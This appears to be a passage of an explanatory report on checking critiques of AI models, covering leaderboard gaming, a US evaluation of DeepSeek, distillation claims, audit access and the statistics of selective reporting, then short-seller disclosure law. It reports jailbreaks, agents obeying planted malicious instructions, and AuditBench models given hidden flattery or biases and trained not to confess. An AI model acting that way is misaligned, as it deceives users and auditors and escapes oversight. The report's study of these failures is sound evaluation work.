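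LMArena's answer on the identical copies was weaker. It said that their margins of error overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference. This missed the objection, which was that a company could publish whichever of two equally good copies had the luckier score. In this case, four other models ranked between the two. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, complained that LMArena's first replies on Twitter also avoided this issue.

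Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) later proved, in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, that submitting extra copies helps a company whose model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first, even if every voter behaves exactly as the site's statistics assume. In their study the company releases all the copies publicly, so the advantage doesn't depend on secrecy.

Two of the smaller disputes were mostly about wording. LMArena said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not the 8.8% the paper had implied. The revised paper gives 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and 29.7% to models whose weights (the trained model's numbers) are public but whose training data or code is not, for a total of 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also denied having an "unstated policy", because it had published its rules on pre-release testing in March 2024. In the same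 reply, it promised to state explicitly that companies may test several variants, which suggests that the published rules had not made this clear.

The critics got some of what they asked for. Arena's rules as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, promise a public list of retired models. They also mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, which removes much of the luck from the score. Companies may still test several variants without publishing all the scores, a practice Singh and colleagues wanted to stop. The NeurIPS abstract of their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, keeps the earlier version's title and main figures but no longer names the companies.

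Readers may already have been taking small differences in rank too seriously. Yang and Chen compared 394 pairs of neighbouring models on a different leaderboard and found that, even without allowing for hidden variants, the gap in 391 pairs was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better.

### American critics of Chinese models

On 30 September 2025 the US government published a harsh assessment of DeepSeek, based on tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, though CAISI does not regulate DeepSeek. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates".

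CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Its main findings were:

- The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best.
- With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's rules), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
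- Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone can download the same models and repeat the tests that used public benchmarks. Outsiders can't easily check the results from CAISI's own benchmarks. DeepSeek does not appear to have answered the report point by point.

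The jailbreak finding is believable. DeepSeek itself had warned in a *Nature* paper earlier that month that its open models were vulnerable. In January 2025 Cisco, which sells AI security products, reported that DeepSeek's R1 model failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. But in the same test Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, failed to block 96% of them. The weakness was therefore not limited to Chinese models, and a comparison with other American models would have produced a smaller gap.

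The claim about cost is the weakest. NIST claims in its heading that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, but its evidence is that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. A buyer could reasonably conclude that a cheaper American option existed, but not that American models were cheaper in general. The figures for hijacked agents and party narratives are also hard to use, because the announcement gives ratios without the underlying rates. A twelvefold difference could mean 1% versus 12% or 5% versus 60%, which are very different problems.

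American developers have separately accused Chinese companies of distilling their models, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often distill their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use the technique to build competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These companies sell cheaper rivals to Claude, and Anthropic used the accusation to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

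On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies also accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The agencies' support adds more credibility if they had their own evidence than if they relied on what the accusing developers told them. Outsiders can't test the accusation, because those developers hold the account records. A model sounding like Claude is weak evidence of distillation, since the internet contains a lot of text that Claude wrote. DeepSeek made a similar argument about OpenAI in its *Nature* paper, saying that it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's answers but that some of the web pages it collected contained them.

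Even if all the accounts were real, it would still be unclear how much they mattered. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason the Chinese have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, under 1% of the total, though a small number of well-chosen answers can be valuable. In July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as standard practice, which does not deny that it happened.

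### A critique whose core is a judgement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The centre, a nonprofit that researches and campaigns on AI risks, gains attention from such statements. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, a rival developer. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signatories wanted faster AI development, and others were safety researchers. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

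The only claim in the organisers' statement that documents can settle is that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, and this is true. Anthropic's stated reason was that stopping alone would not make anyone safer if less careful competitors carried on.

A second claim, that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, is partly checkable. The warnings are public, and Anthropic uses Claude to write much of its code. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists AI that does its own research among the risks it studies. Whether this amounts to a race depends on the company's motives. Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is coming anyway and that it is better to have cautious developers at the front. Someone who accepts this will see the same work as a precaution.

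No document can settle the conclusion, because "safe" could mean safer than competitors or safe enough for the public. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but not to Anthropic. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, signed the November statement. His signature is consistent with those grades, because a company can do better than its worst rivals and still fall short of what he thinks is necessary.

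The British and American government institutes and METR, an independent evaluator, have tested Anthropic's models. This is evidence that the company is open to scrutiny, though it doesn't show that the models passed. Some of the company's critics also use the word "safe" differently from the November signatories. In AI Now Institute's *AI Company Anthropic Amends Core Safety Principle Amid Growing Competition in Sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, says that Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from current chatbots. An investor using any of these verdicts would first have to decide which kind of safety mattered.

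### Which errors the critics' interests predicted

| Critique | Critic's main interest | Main weakness | Type of error | In the critic's favour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gender Shades* | Academic career, campaign | Readers applied it to identifying people | Interpretation, mostly by others | Yes |
| Epic's sepsis model | Academic career; also a customer | No tuning to the hospital, according to Epic | Test design, disputed | Yes |
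| Legal research tools | Academic career | Wrong product in the first version | Test design | No |
| *The Illusion of Thinking* | Rival developer | Impossible puzzles; "fundamental barriers" | Test design; interpretation | Yes |
| *The Leaderboard Illusion* | Rival developer | Gain of 100 points | Severity | Yes |
| DeepSeek evaluation | Government promoting its own industry | Cost claim based on one model | Interpretation | Yes |
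| Distillation | Rival developers | Effect on Chinese progress unproven | Severity, unresolved | Yes |
| Statement on Anthropic | Campaign group with a link to a rival | No agreed standard of safety | Judgement | Cannot say |

Almost every error favoured the critic, but this is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it seems. A mistake that makes the target look good tends to stop a critique from being published or becoming famous, so the well-known errors would mostly favour the critic even if critics were honest.

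The type of error is more informative. Pure errors of fact were rare. Rival developers and the US government made the boldest claims about what their findings meant, as the short sellers did with St. Jude and AMD. The Stanford and Michigan researchers had no product to sell, and the disputes about their work were over which product and settings they used. With so few cases, this is only a pattern to look for elsewhere.

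Commercial interest seems to be a poor explanation for test design. Apple gained nothing lasting from using impossible puzzles, since any reader could expose them with a known mathematical result, and the mistake distracted people from its better evidence. Carelessness is a more likely cause. Disclosing Apple's commercial interest would have warned readers about the conclusion, but they would still have had to check whether the puzzles had solutions.

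The critics' interests also influenced what they investigated. Cohere examined the leaderboard because its model seemed to be losing out, and it found a practice that companies with private variants on the site had no reason to publicise. LMArena needed those companies to keep submitting models. Without a disgruntled competitor, the 27 variants might have stayed private.

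## How to check a critique of an AI model

A hospital, newspaper or regulator can check much of a critique without special equipment. The early steps in this procedure are cheap and sometimes make the later ones unnecessary:

1. Split the critique into separate claims.
2. Mark each claim as verifiable now, verifiable later or a judgement.
3. Find out which version of the model the critic tested, and with what settings, prompts and grading method.
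4. Rerun a sample, using some of the critic's prompts and some new ones.
5. Put the same prompts to rival models and, where it makes sense, to people.
6. Read the target's reply.
7. Decide what action the evidence supports.

A journalist on a deadline might only have time for the first three steps and 30 prompts, but a buyer about to sign a long contract should complete all seven steps. A regulator can often demand internal documents too. A developer checking a critique of its own model can search the company's records, but someone who didn't build the model should do the grading.

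### Splitting the critique into claims

Suppose a vendor that sells safety filters to hospitals publishes a report headed "Hospital chatbot gives dangerous drug advice one time in five". The vendor asked the chatbot 60 questions about taking two drugs together, and another AI model graded 12 of the answers as wrong. The vendor makes several further claims:

| Claim | Mark | What would settle it |
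|---|---|---|
| The chatbot got 12 of these 60 questions wrong | Verifiable now | The questions, answers and grades |
| It gets a fifth of all such questions wrong | Verifiable now | New questions, put to the same version |
| It does worse than rival chatbots | Verifiable now | The same new questions, put to the rivals |
| The developer knew before release | Verifiable later | Internal test results and messages |
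| Its wrong answers are dangerous | Judgement | Pharmacists' opinions, which may differ |
| Hospitals should stop using it | Judgement | Depends on what they would use instead |

A claim is verifiable now if the checker can get the evidence today, and verifiable later if the evidence is still private or doesn't exist yet. People can still disagree about a judgement after agreeing on all the facts.

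The vendor's transcripts can prove that the chatbot got 12 of the 60 questions wrong, but not that it gets a fifth of all such questions wrong, because the result may be partly due to chance or the vendor may have picked hard questions. The broader claim is in the headline, along with the word "dangerous", for which the vendor has offered no evidence.

### What black-box access can settle

Most outside critics, and most people checking their work, have only black-box access. That is enough to prove that a fault exists, because other people can reproduce the failure, but not to prove that a fault is absent. As a rule of thumb, after *n* randomly chosen prompts without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 3/*n*. After 300 clean prompts it could be 1%, which would mean 10,000 bad answers a day from a chatbot that answers a million questions a day. A model that misbehaves only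 when a prompt contains a particular phrase would probably pass the test.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what deeper access would add. With white-box access, auditors can inspect a model's weights and internal activity, and retrain it to bring out abilities that its developer tried to suppress. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

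One example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box tester can compare the answers it gives to self-described liberals and conservatives, but can never try every question. If auditors found no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal activity, they would have much stronger evidence that it doesn't pander to users' political views.

| Claim about a model | Access needed |
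|---|---|
| A certain prompt makes it break its rules | Black-box |
| It fails more often than a rival on one kind of question | Black-box access to both models |
| It has no hidden bias towards one country | Internal access helps, but may not prove it |
| A separate filter, not the model, blocks harmful answers | Access to the filter and the model separately |
| Its developer trained it on private medical records | The training data, unless the model repeats a record |
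| Its developer ignored a failed safety test | Internal test results and messages |

Newer evidence complicates the case for white-box access. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. It then gave an AI investigator ten guesses at each model's behaviour. With ordinary chat access, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its success rate rose to 58.0% when a second AI model wrote many varied openings for the tested model to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity had success rates below 58.0%, and one cut the rate to 22.3%.

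These results don't refute Casper and colleagues, because the investigator never saw any training data or company records, and a more skilled one might have made better use of the internal tools. But they show that a clean black-box result is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose a checker thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has one. An investigator who would find it 35.5% of the time, and who never raises false alarms, finds nothing. The chance then drops only to 39%.

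Test results also depend on the tester's skill and on how much time they have. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that black-box results are sensitive to the techniques a tester uses to draw out a model's abilities. They report that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. A critic who tests a model after release can take longer, but usually has to test it with the developer's safeguards switched on.

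Outsiders can't count on getting more access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), access still depends on the developer's discretion, and access to internals is very limited. Models with published weights are an exception, though their training data and the developer's records usually stay private.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, suggest grading each finding by the investigator's level of access to the system. In their example, an AI financial adviser starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. Its developer traces the behaviour to corrupted training data (high confidence), the firm using it reconstructs events from its records (medium confidence), and a regulator has only the outputs (low confidence). This grading makes sense for claims about causes, but someone with only black-box access can still establish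 almost beyond doubt that a particular prompt produces a particular answer, provided that version of the model is still available.

### Fixing the version, settings and grading

A product name isn't enough to identify a model, because developers update models without changing the name. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to keep full transcripts with timestamps and the version label that the developer's system reports. Investigators still have to trust that label, since outsiders have no standard way to verify which model produced an answer.

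The settings can also change the result. Temperature controls how random the answers are, and a model may also have web search, an adjustable amount of reasoning, or hidden instructions from the company that deployed it. Scale AI sets a good example by publishing the temperature, the instructions to the models and the dated version of the AI model that does the grading for its leaderboard on a test of expert knowledge.

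Small changes in wording can greatly affect a model's performance. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording questions from a popular multiple-choice test lowered six models' accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points, and by almost 20 points in law. This is probably because the models had seen some of the original questions in training. A checker should therefore try several wordings before concluding that a model can or can't do something.

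The checker also needs to know what the critic counted as a failure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that most tests give no credit for "I don't know". That may be reasonable in a quiz, but a chatbot that tells a patient to ask a pharmacist hasn't made the same mistake as one that recommends a harmful combination of drugs. A critic who counts both as failures can report an alarming failure rate even if few of the answers were harmful.

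Expert graders make mistakes too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research showing that differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass or fail results in a British medical examination. In a computing study, 28 graders using the same marking guide hardly agreed with one another. Two people should therefore grade some of the answers separately, without knowing which model wrote them.

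### How selective reporting creates a fault

The number of prompts determines how precisely a rerun can measure a failure rate. The usual 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the failure rate and *n* is the number of prompts. If the rate is near 10%, 50 prompts give a margin of about 8 percentage points either way, 200 give 4 and 800 give 2. The prompts have to be different from one another, because asking one question 800 times measures only how the model handles that question.

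This margin holds only if the critic ran one test and published it. Suppose instead that a critic tests a chatbot on 20 categories of question, such as tax, travel and medicine, with 50 prompts in each, and that the true failure rate is 5% in every category.

Each category has a 3.8% chance of showing six or more failures, a rate of at least 12%. The chance that none of the 20 categories does is 0.962²⁰, or about 46%, so there is about a 54% chance that at least one does. If that category is medicine, the critic can correctly report that the chatbot failed 12% of the medical questions, over twice its average rate, even though it has no special problem with medicine.

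A fresh sample exposes this, because the category that did worst by luck is no more likely than the others to do badly again. If the checker writes 50 new medical prompts, there is less than a 4% chance that the failure rate will reach 12% a second time. A sample of 200 separates luck from a real fault more clearly:

| True failure rate | Expected failures in 200 new prompts | Usual range |
|---|---|---|
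| 5% | 10 | 4 to 16 |
| 12% | 24 | 15 to 33 |

The checker shouldn't add the critic's original 50 prompts to the new ones, since that would carry the lucky result into the new total.

If a rerun isn't possible, the checker should at least ask how many categories the critic tested. If there were 20 categories and the true failure rate in each was 5%, the chance that any of them would show nine or more failures out of 50 is only about 1.5%, so a result like that would be hard to dismiss as luck.

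Critics can do the same thing without dividing their questions into categories. Someone who tries five wordings on each of four models has 20 results to choose from, and may honestly remember only the most striking one.

### When critics choose questions that models have missed

A fresh sample doesn't help if the checker selects the new questions in the same biased way. Humanity's First Exam, released on 24 November 2026, is a useful example because Google DeepMind explains how it chose the questions. The exam has 544 questions that most people should find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Google tested 18 models, including its own Gemini and those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the exam is an outside critique only of the other companies' models.

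*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 136 groups of questions, each containing four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but passed an average of only 85.8% of the groups when a model had to answer all four variants correctly on every attempt.

Each group started from one question. To choose these questions, Google tried each candidate four times on five models: two of its own, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. It kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once and reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd.

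An invented example shows how this affects the failure rate. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate questions. Each model fails 1% of the time on 900 of them and 20% of the time on the other 100, so the average failure rate is 2.9%. Every question gets 20 tries in all.

| Type of question | Candidates | Chance of at least one error in 20 tries | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 1% of the time | 900 | 18% | 164 |
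| Wrong 20% of the time | 100 | 99% | 99 |

The average failure rate on the remaining 263 questions is about 8%, nearly three times the rate for the whole pool, even though no model has become worse.

The exam's questions were chosen because models had missed them, so its failure rates don't measure how often models get ordinary easy questions wrong. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with a success rate of 96% to 98% could still fail most tasks that involve many steps. The arithmetic is right, since at 97% a run of 23 steps is more likely than not to contain an error. But a success rate on these questions is a poor guide to a typical step in a typical task.

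The selection can also distort comparisons between models. A question that only a sixth model tends to get wrong never enters the exam, so developers with no model among the original five have an advantage. Google accepted the same disadvantage as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Rojas (2026) notes in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that a rival's model came first. This offers some reassurance that Google didn't choose questions to favor Gemini.

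The exam is better evidence of inconsistency. The five best models answered every variant in every group correctly at least once in four tries, so they had at least some ability to answer the questions they got wrong. A model that was right 97% of the time and made mistakes at random would give 16 correct answers in a row, four for each variant, only 61% of the time. The real average was 85.8%, which implies that the mistakes were concentrated in certain groups. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a company that uses a model only for text has less reason to worry.

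Selecting questions that models miss also selects questions with wrong official answers. The older and much harder *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) started with 70,000 questions, of which 13,000 were too difficult for leading models, according to The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"*. Suppose 2% of the original questions, or 1,400, had a wrong official answer. A model that answered one of them correctly would be marked wrong, so nearly all 1,400 would be among the 13,000, making up about 11% of them.

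Human reviewers then refined the remaining questions, but they missed some errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible official answers.

To learn how a model performs in ordinary use, a checker should write new questions of the relevant kind and keep all of them, including those that every model gets right. It also helps to read some of the critic's questions and work out the answers. Outsiders can do this for the 112 public questions in Google's exam, but not for the 432 that Google keeps private to stop developers from training on them.

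### Comparing with rival models and people

A comparison with rivals should also use new prompts. If a critic spent a week refining an attack against one chatbot, it will probably work best on that one. Running it unchanged on the others makes them look safer than they are. It would be fair to either spend a week attacking each chatbot or write the prompts before testing any of them.

Critics often say that a model fails at something any person could do, but fewer test whether people can do it. *BrainBench* (2026) contains 100 common-sense questions meant to be trivial for humans, but it has no formal human results to compare with the models'. It also has only five questions per category, so one answer changes a category's score by 20 percentage points.

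SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, has a human score of 83.7%, based on nine people. Its website once claimed that people did better than every model, including one that scored 81.9%, but has since crossed the claim out. Another nine people could easily have scored several points higher or lower, so a gap of less than two points was never strong evidence for the claim.

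Buyers should compare an AI model with what they would use instead, which is rarely an average person. For a hospital considering a chatbot, the alternative might be a pharmacist or a drug database.

### Reading the target's reply

A denial is weak evidence by itself, as Brendel and Ryans's figures on short sellers' targets showed. A specific denial is more useful because the checker can test it. If a developer says that the critic used an outdated version of the model, the checker should be able to confirm this from the version label in the transcripts. A reply that attacks the critic's motives and ignores the numbers doesn't help the checker judge whether they are right.

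A developer's new data deserves the same scrutiny as the original critique, since the developer can also run 20 tests and publish the best result. The checker should ask how many questions the developer used, who wrote them and what counted as a failure. Sometimes the developer offers only a statement about private data. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI assured METR, an evaluator, that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Outsiders can't check such an assurance, but it is more specific than a general denial, and the company would be embarrassed if the internal results came out and contradicted it.

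A silent repair, which the developer makes without announcing it, can hide a fault that is still there. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test cases can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. To find out, the checker should run the critic's original prompts alongside new ones of the same kind. Suppose 20 of the critic's 50 prompts failed before the change:

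| Failures now, critic's 50 prompts | Failures now, 50 new prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 20 | No repair |
| 1 | 19 | The developer fixed only the published examples |
| 1 | 2 | The developer fixed the fault, or another update removed it |

A fix suggests that the model had a fault, but it doesn't mean the developer has admitted to one. Developers update their models often, and a change made for another reason can remove a fault by accident. Without transcripts from before the change, people outside the company may be unable to tell whether the critic was right.

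An internal investigation is a more worrying sign than a denial, as it was for short sellers' targets. But it doesn't show that the critique is correct, and the developer may have announced it mainly to calm customers. The investigation's value depends on who conducts it, what they can see and whether the developer promises to publish the results. An investigation with access to training data and staff messages could settle claims that black-box tests can't. If the developer publishes nothing by its deadline, readers should become more suspicious, though its lawyers may have advised it to keep quiet.

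A legal threat shows that the developer expects the critique to harm it, but an accurate critique can do more harm than a false one. If the critic publishes the lawyers' letter, it is worth reading. The checker can test any particular sentence that the lawyers call false. If they complain about the general impression instead, the individual facts may be right. A lawsuit may eventually make internal documents public.

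### From headline to verdict

The hospital in the invented example must now decide what to do about its chatbot. The vendor reported 12 wrong answers out of 60, or 20%. The Wilson interval, a confidence interval suited to small samples, runs from 12% to 32%, so "one time in five" is only a rough estimate.

While it investigates, the hospital tells staff not to use the chatbot for questions about drug combinations. This restriction does little harm and is easy to reverse, so the hospital doesn't need much evidence to impose it.

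The hospital then reruns the vendor's 60 questions on the same version, with the same settings and the same AI grader. The grader marks 11 answers wrong, so the vendor seems to have reported its test honestly. But the vendor says in a note on its method that it chose questions an older version of the chatbot had missed. So the hospital takes 400 new questions from its pharmacy's enquiry log without first trying them on any model. The grader marks 48 of the 400 answers wrong, or 12%.

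The AI grader makes mistakes too. To measure them, pharmacists mark a separate set of answers, 200 wrong and 200 right. The grader catches 90% of the wrong ones but also objects to 5% of the right ones. The formula used earlier for short sellers' confirmation rates can correct for this:

(0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 8.2%

That is about 33 wrong answers out of 400. Allowing for chance in both the 400 questions and the test of the grader, the 95% interval is about 3% to 13%. The same correction would lower the vendor's 20% only to about 18%, so most of the difference probably comes from the vendor's choice of questions and from chance.

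The hospital measures severity separately. Pharmacists who don't know which product wrote the answers read the 48 that the grader rejected, and find that 30 are wrong. They judge 22 of the 30 harmless, mostly because the chatbot warned against a safe combination. Another six could make a patient briefly ill, and two could put a patient in intensive care.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
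| Vendor's failure rate | 20% | 12% to 32% |
| Hospital's failure rate, AI grader | 12% | 9% to 16% |
| Hospital's failure rate, corrected | 8% | 3% to 13% |
| Answers that could cause grave harm | 0.5% | 0.1% to 1.8% |

The last figure is the most important in the table, though it may be slightly low because the grader probably missed about three wrong answers, which the pharmacists never saw. If staff ask 10,000 such questions a year, the hospital should expect about 50 potentially disastrous answers, and possibly as many as 180. A chatbot that was wrong 20% of the time would be less dangerous if its only errors were being too cautious.

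Two rival chatbots have 44 and 52 answers rejected on the same 400 questions, so this one shows no sign of being worse. The hospital's drug database gets only four wrong, none of them dangerous.

The developer replies that the report is misleading and that its product is "99% safe", without saying how many questions it tested or what it means by safe. If it means that 99% of answers pose no risk of grave harm, the hospital's results are consistent with that figure, but they also show why 99% isn't good enough for this purpose.

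The evidence supports making the ban on drug combination questions permanent and sending staff to the database instead. It doesn't support replacing the chatbot with a rival, or ending its use for other work the hospital has tested. The vendor's filter might be worth buying if it catches the two dangerous answers without blocking many good ones. The hospital can check this by running the filter on the 400 answers it already has.

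A journalist with the same results could report that the chatbot gets about 8% of these questions wrong, and that two rivals do about as badly. The hospital can't tell whether the developer knew about the problem before release. A regulator that can demand the developer's test results could find out, and two potentially disastrous answers in 400 justify asking for them.

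## Writing a disclosure rule for interested critics

Readers who can't check a critique themselves have to rely partly on knowing who paid for it and who profits if they believe it. A hospital that can rerun a vendor's test, however, has little need to know what the vendor sells. A disclosure rule sets out what critics must tell their readers. Securities law has the most detailed rules of this kind, and in June 2026 an American jury convicted a critic who had often announced his financial interest but hidden what he planned to do next.

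### The case against Andrew Left

On 1 June 2026 a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted Andrew Left, the founder of Citron Research, on 13 of 17 counts, one for running a securities fraud scheme and 12 for securities fraud. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, he made at least $21 million through the fraud between 2018 and 2023.

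The short seller Andrew Left was convicted of misleading people about his own trading, sometimes by praising a company. Prosecutors didn't need to show that his research was wrong. The law firm Fenwick notes in *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026) that some of the companies he attacked later got into trouble with regulators for fraudulent practices.

In November 2018 he asked a portfolio manager to put together a case that Nvidia's shares had fallen too far. He bought call options that expired three days later, then tweeted "Citron buys $NVDA" and predicted that the price, then about $144, would reach $165 before $120. Less than two hours later, with the price at about $150, he had sold everything he bought before the tweet, for a profit of at least $960,000. The price had risen only about a third of the way to his target. His prediction was right,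 since Nvidia passed $165 within two weeks without first falling to $120.

In other cases Left told plainer lies. Prosecutors said that in January 2019 he shorted Roku, which makes streaming boxes, called it "uninvestible" and then claimed to be watching "from the side". He made $700,000 from the short that day, according to Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* (2026). When a CNBC interviewer asked whether he was still as short of the cannabis company Cronos as he had been that morning, Left said he had taken a "small size" off. The SEC alleged that he had already closed more than 75% of the position, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Charges Short Publisher for Manipulation Scheme Targeting Retail Investors*.

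Prosecutors also accused him of hiding his dealings with a hedge fund by fabricating invoices and sending payments through a third party, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Andrew Left*.

Judge Virginia Phillips set Left's sentencing for 31 August 2026. The main count carries a maximum of 25 years. Left's lawyers asked for a mistrial because the jurors had filled in an old verdict form. The form included an 18th count that was never part of the trial, and the jurors found him guilty of that too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026). Left has also said he will appeal. A higher court could reject the reasoning behind the verdict, so any rule on AI critics that borrows it should allow for that.

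### How a true statement about a position can mislead

American law does not generally require short sellers to publish their positions, but they can get into legal trouble when they choose to talk about them. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that complete silence does not violate the part of rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, but a half-truth can. The Court compared a child who eats a whole cake and doesn't mention it with one who eats a whole cake and tells his parents that he had dessert.

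"We are short" can be a half-truth of this kind. A reader is likely to infer that the author will lose money if the report is wrong, and so to trust the report more. If the author has already placed an order to close the position that afternoon, the statement is accurate when published, but the inference is mistaken.

Judge Sherilyn Peace Garnett accepted this theory in April 2025, in the SEC's separate civil case against Left. As Stempel reported for Reuters, she wrote that people who declare their trades for investors to follow "have a duty to tell the whole truth", including any intention to trade inconsistently with their published target prices. She was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so she had to assume the SEC's account of the facts was true.

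In *Zweig v. Hearst* (1979), a newspaper columnist had bought shares at a discount and then recommended them. A federal appeals court held that he should have told readers that he owned the shares and intended to sell them when the price rose.

### Why "may trade" is weaker than "will trade"

Left's defence relied heavily on a disclaimer telling readers that he might trade at any time. Edwin Dorsey, a former newsletter publisher who watched most of the trial, summarised the prosecution's answer in Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* as saying that someone who knows he will trade should write "will". The jurors asked for more information about the disclaimer during the trial. In the civil case, Garnett had already ruled that a disclaimer alone does not automatically remove the duty to disclose, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Short Seller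 Loses Bid to Toss SEC Fraud Case* (2025).

A hypothetical example shows what the reader loses. Suppose 60% of activist short sellers close their positions within a day, and later events confirm 25% of their allegations. The other 40% hold their positions for months, and later events confirm 50% of their allegations.

| What the short seller writes | Chance that the allegation is confirmed |
|---|---|
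| "We may trade at any time" (everyone writes this) | 35% |
| "We will close our position today" | 25% |
| "We will hold for at least three months" | 50% |

"May" is true of both groups, so readers can't use it to tell which one the author belongs to. Nobody has measured how often each group leaves early. The difference might be small, because an honest fund with little capital also has good reason to do so.

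Short sellers have since changed the wording of their disclosures. Carson Block's firm, Muddy Waters, used to say it intended to begin covering "a substantial majority" of its position on publication. It now adds "possibly all", which Block calls the "Left Disclosure" in protest. Kerrisdale Capital told readers to assume it had shorted "lots and lots" of stock just before publication and would buy lots and lots immediately afterwards.

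Kerrisdale's version is clear, but if every fund adopts it regardless of its plans, it will be no more informative than "may". A good rule would therefore require critics to disclose things that somebody could later verify. Plans change and are hard to prove, but an order already placed with a broker has a time-stamped record, and Left had often placed such orders before he published.

### Objections to the verdict

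Left argued that he made no false statements in his research, and that punishing him for not revealing his trading plans amounted to compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. He also argued that his readers had lost nothing the law protects, because buyers got their shares, sellers got their money, and all they lacked was information about his intentions. The trial court rejected these arguments. His lawyer had also called it absurd that tweets could move companies worth billions. Nvidia's shares rose about 7% between the tweet and the close that day, then lost nearly all of that gain the next day. This doesn't prove that the tweet moved the price, but it makes it hard to call the idea absurd.

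The free-speech objection is strongest against a general duty to disclose. It is weaker here because Left could have avoided the half-truths by either saying nothing about his position or describing it fully. Another short seller, Gregory Lemelson, had earlier taken a First Amendment challenge to the Supreme Court after the SEC won a case against him (U.S. Department of Justice, *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*). The SEC had accused him of making false statements about a drug company, a more conventional kind of fraud.

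Block objects that the jury instructions borrowed from the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision, which concerned what a company must tell investors in its registration statement. Citron issued no shares and owed its Twitter followers no special duty. That distinction is fair, but the rule against half-truths doesn't depend on *Omnicare*. Rule 10b-5 forbids "any person" to make a statement about securities misleading by leaving out facts.

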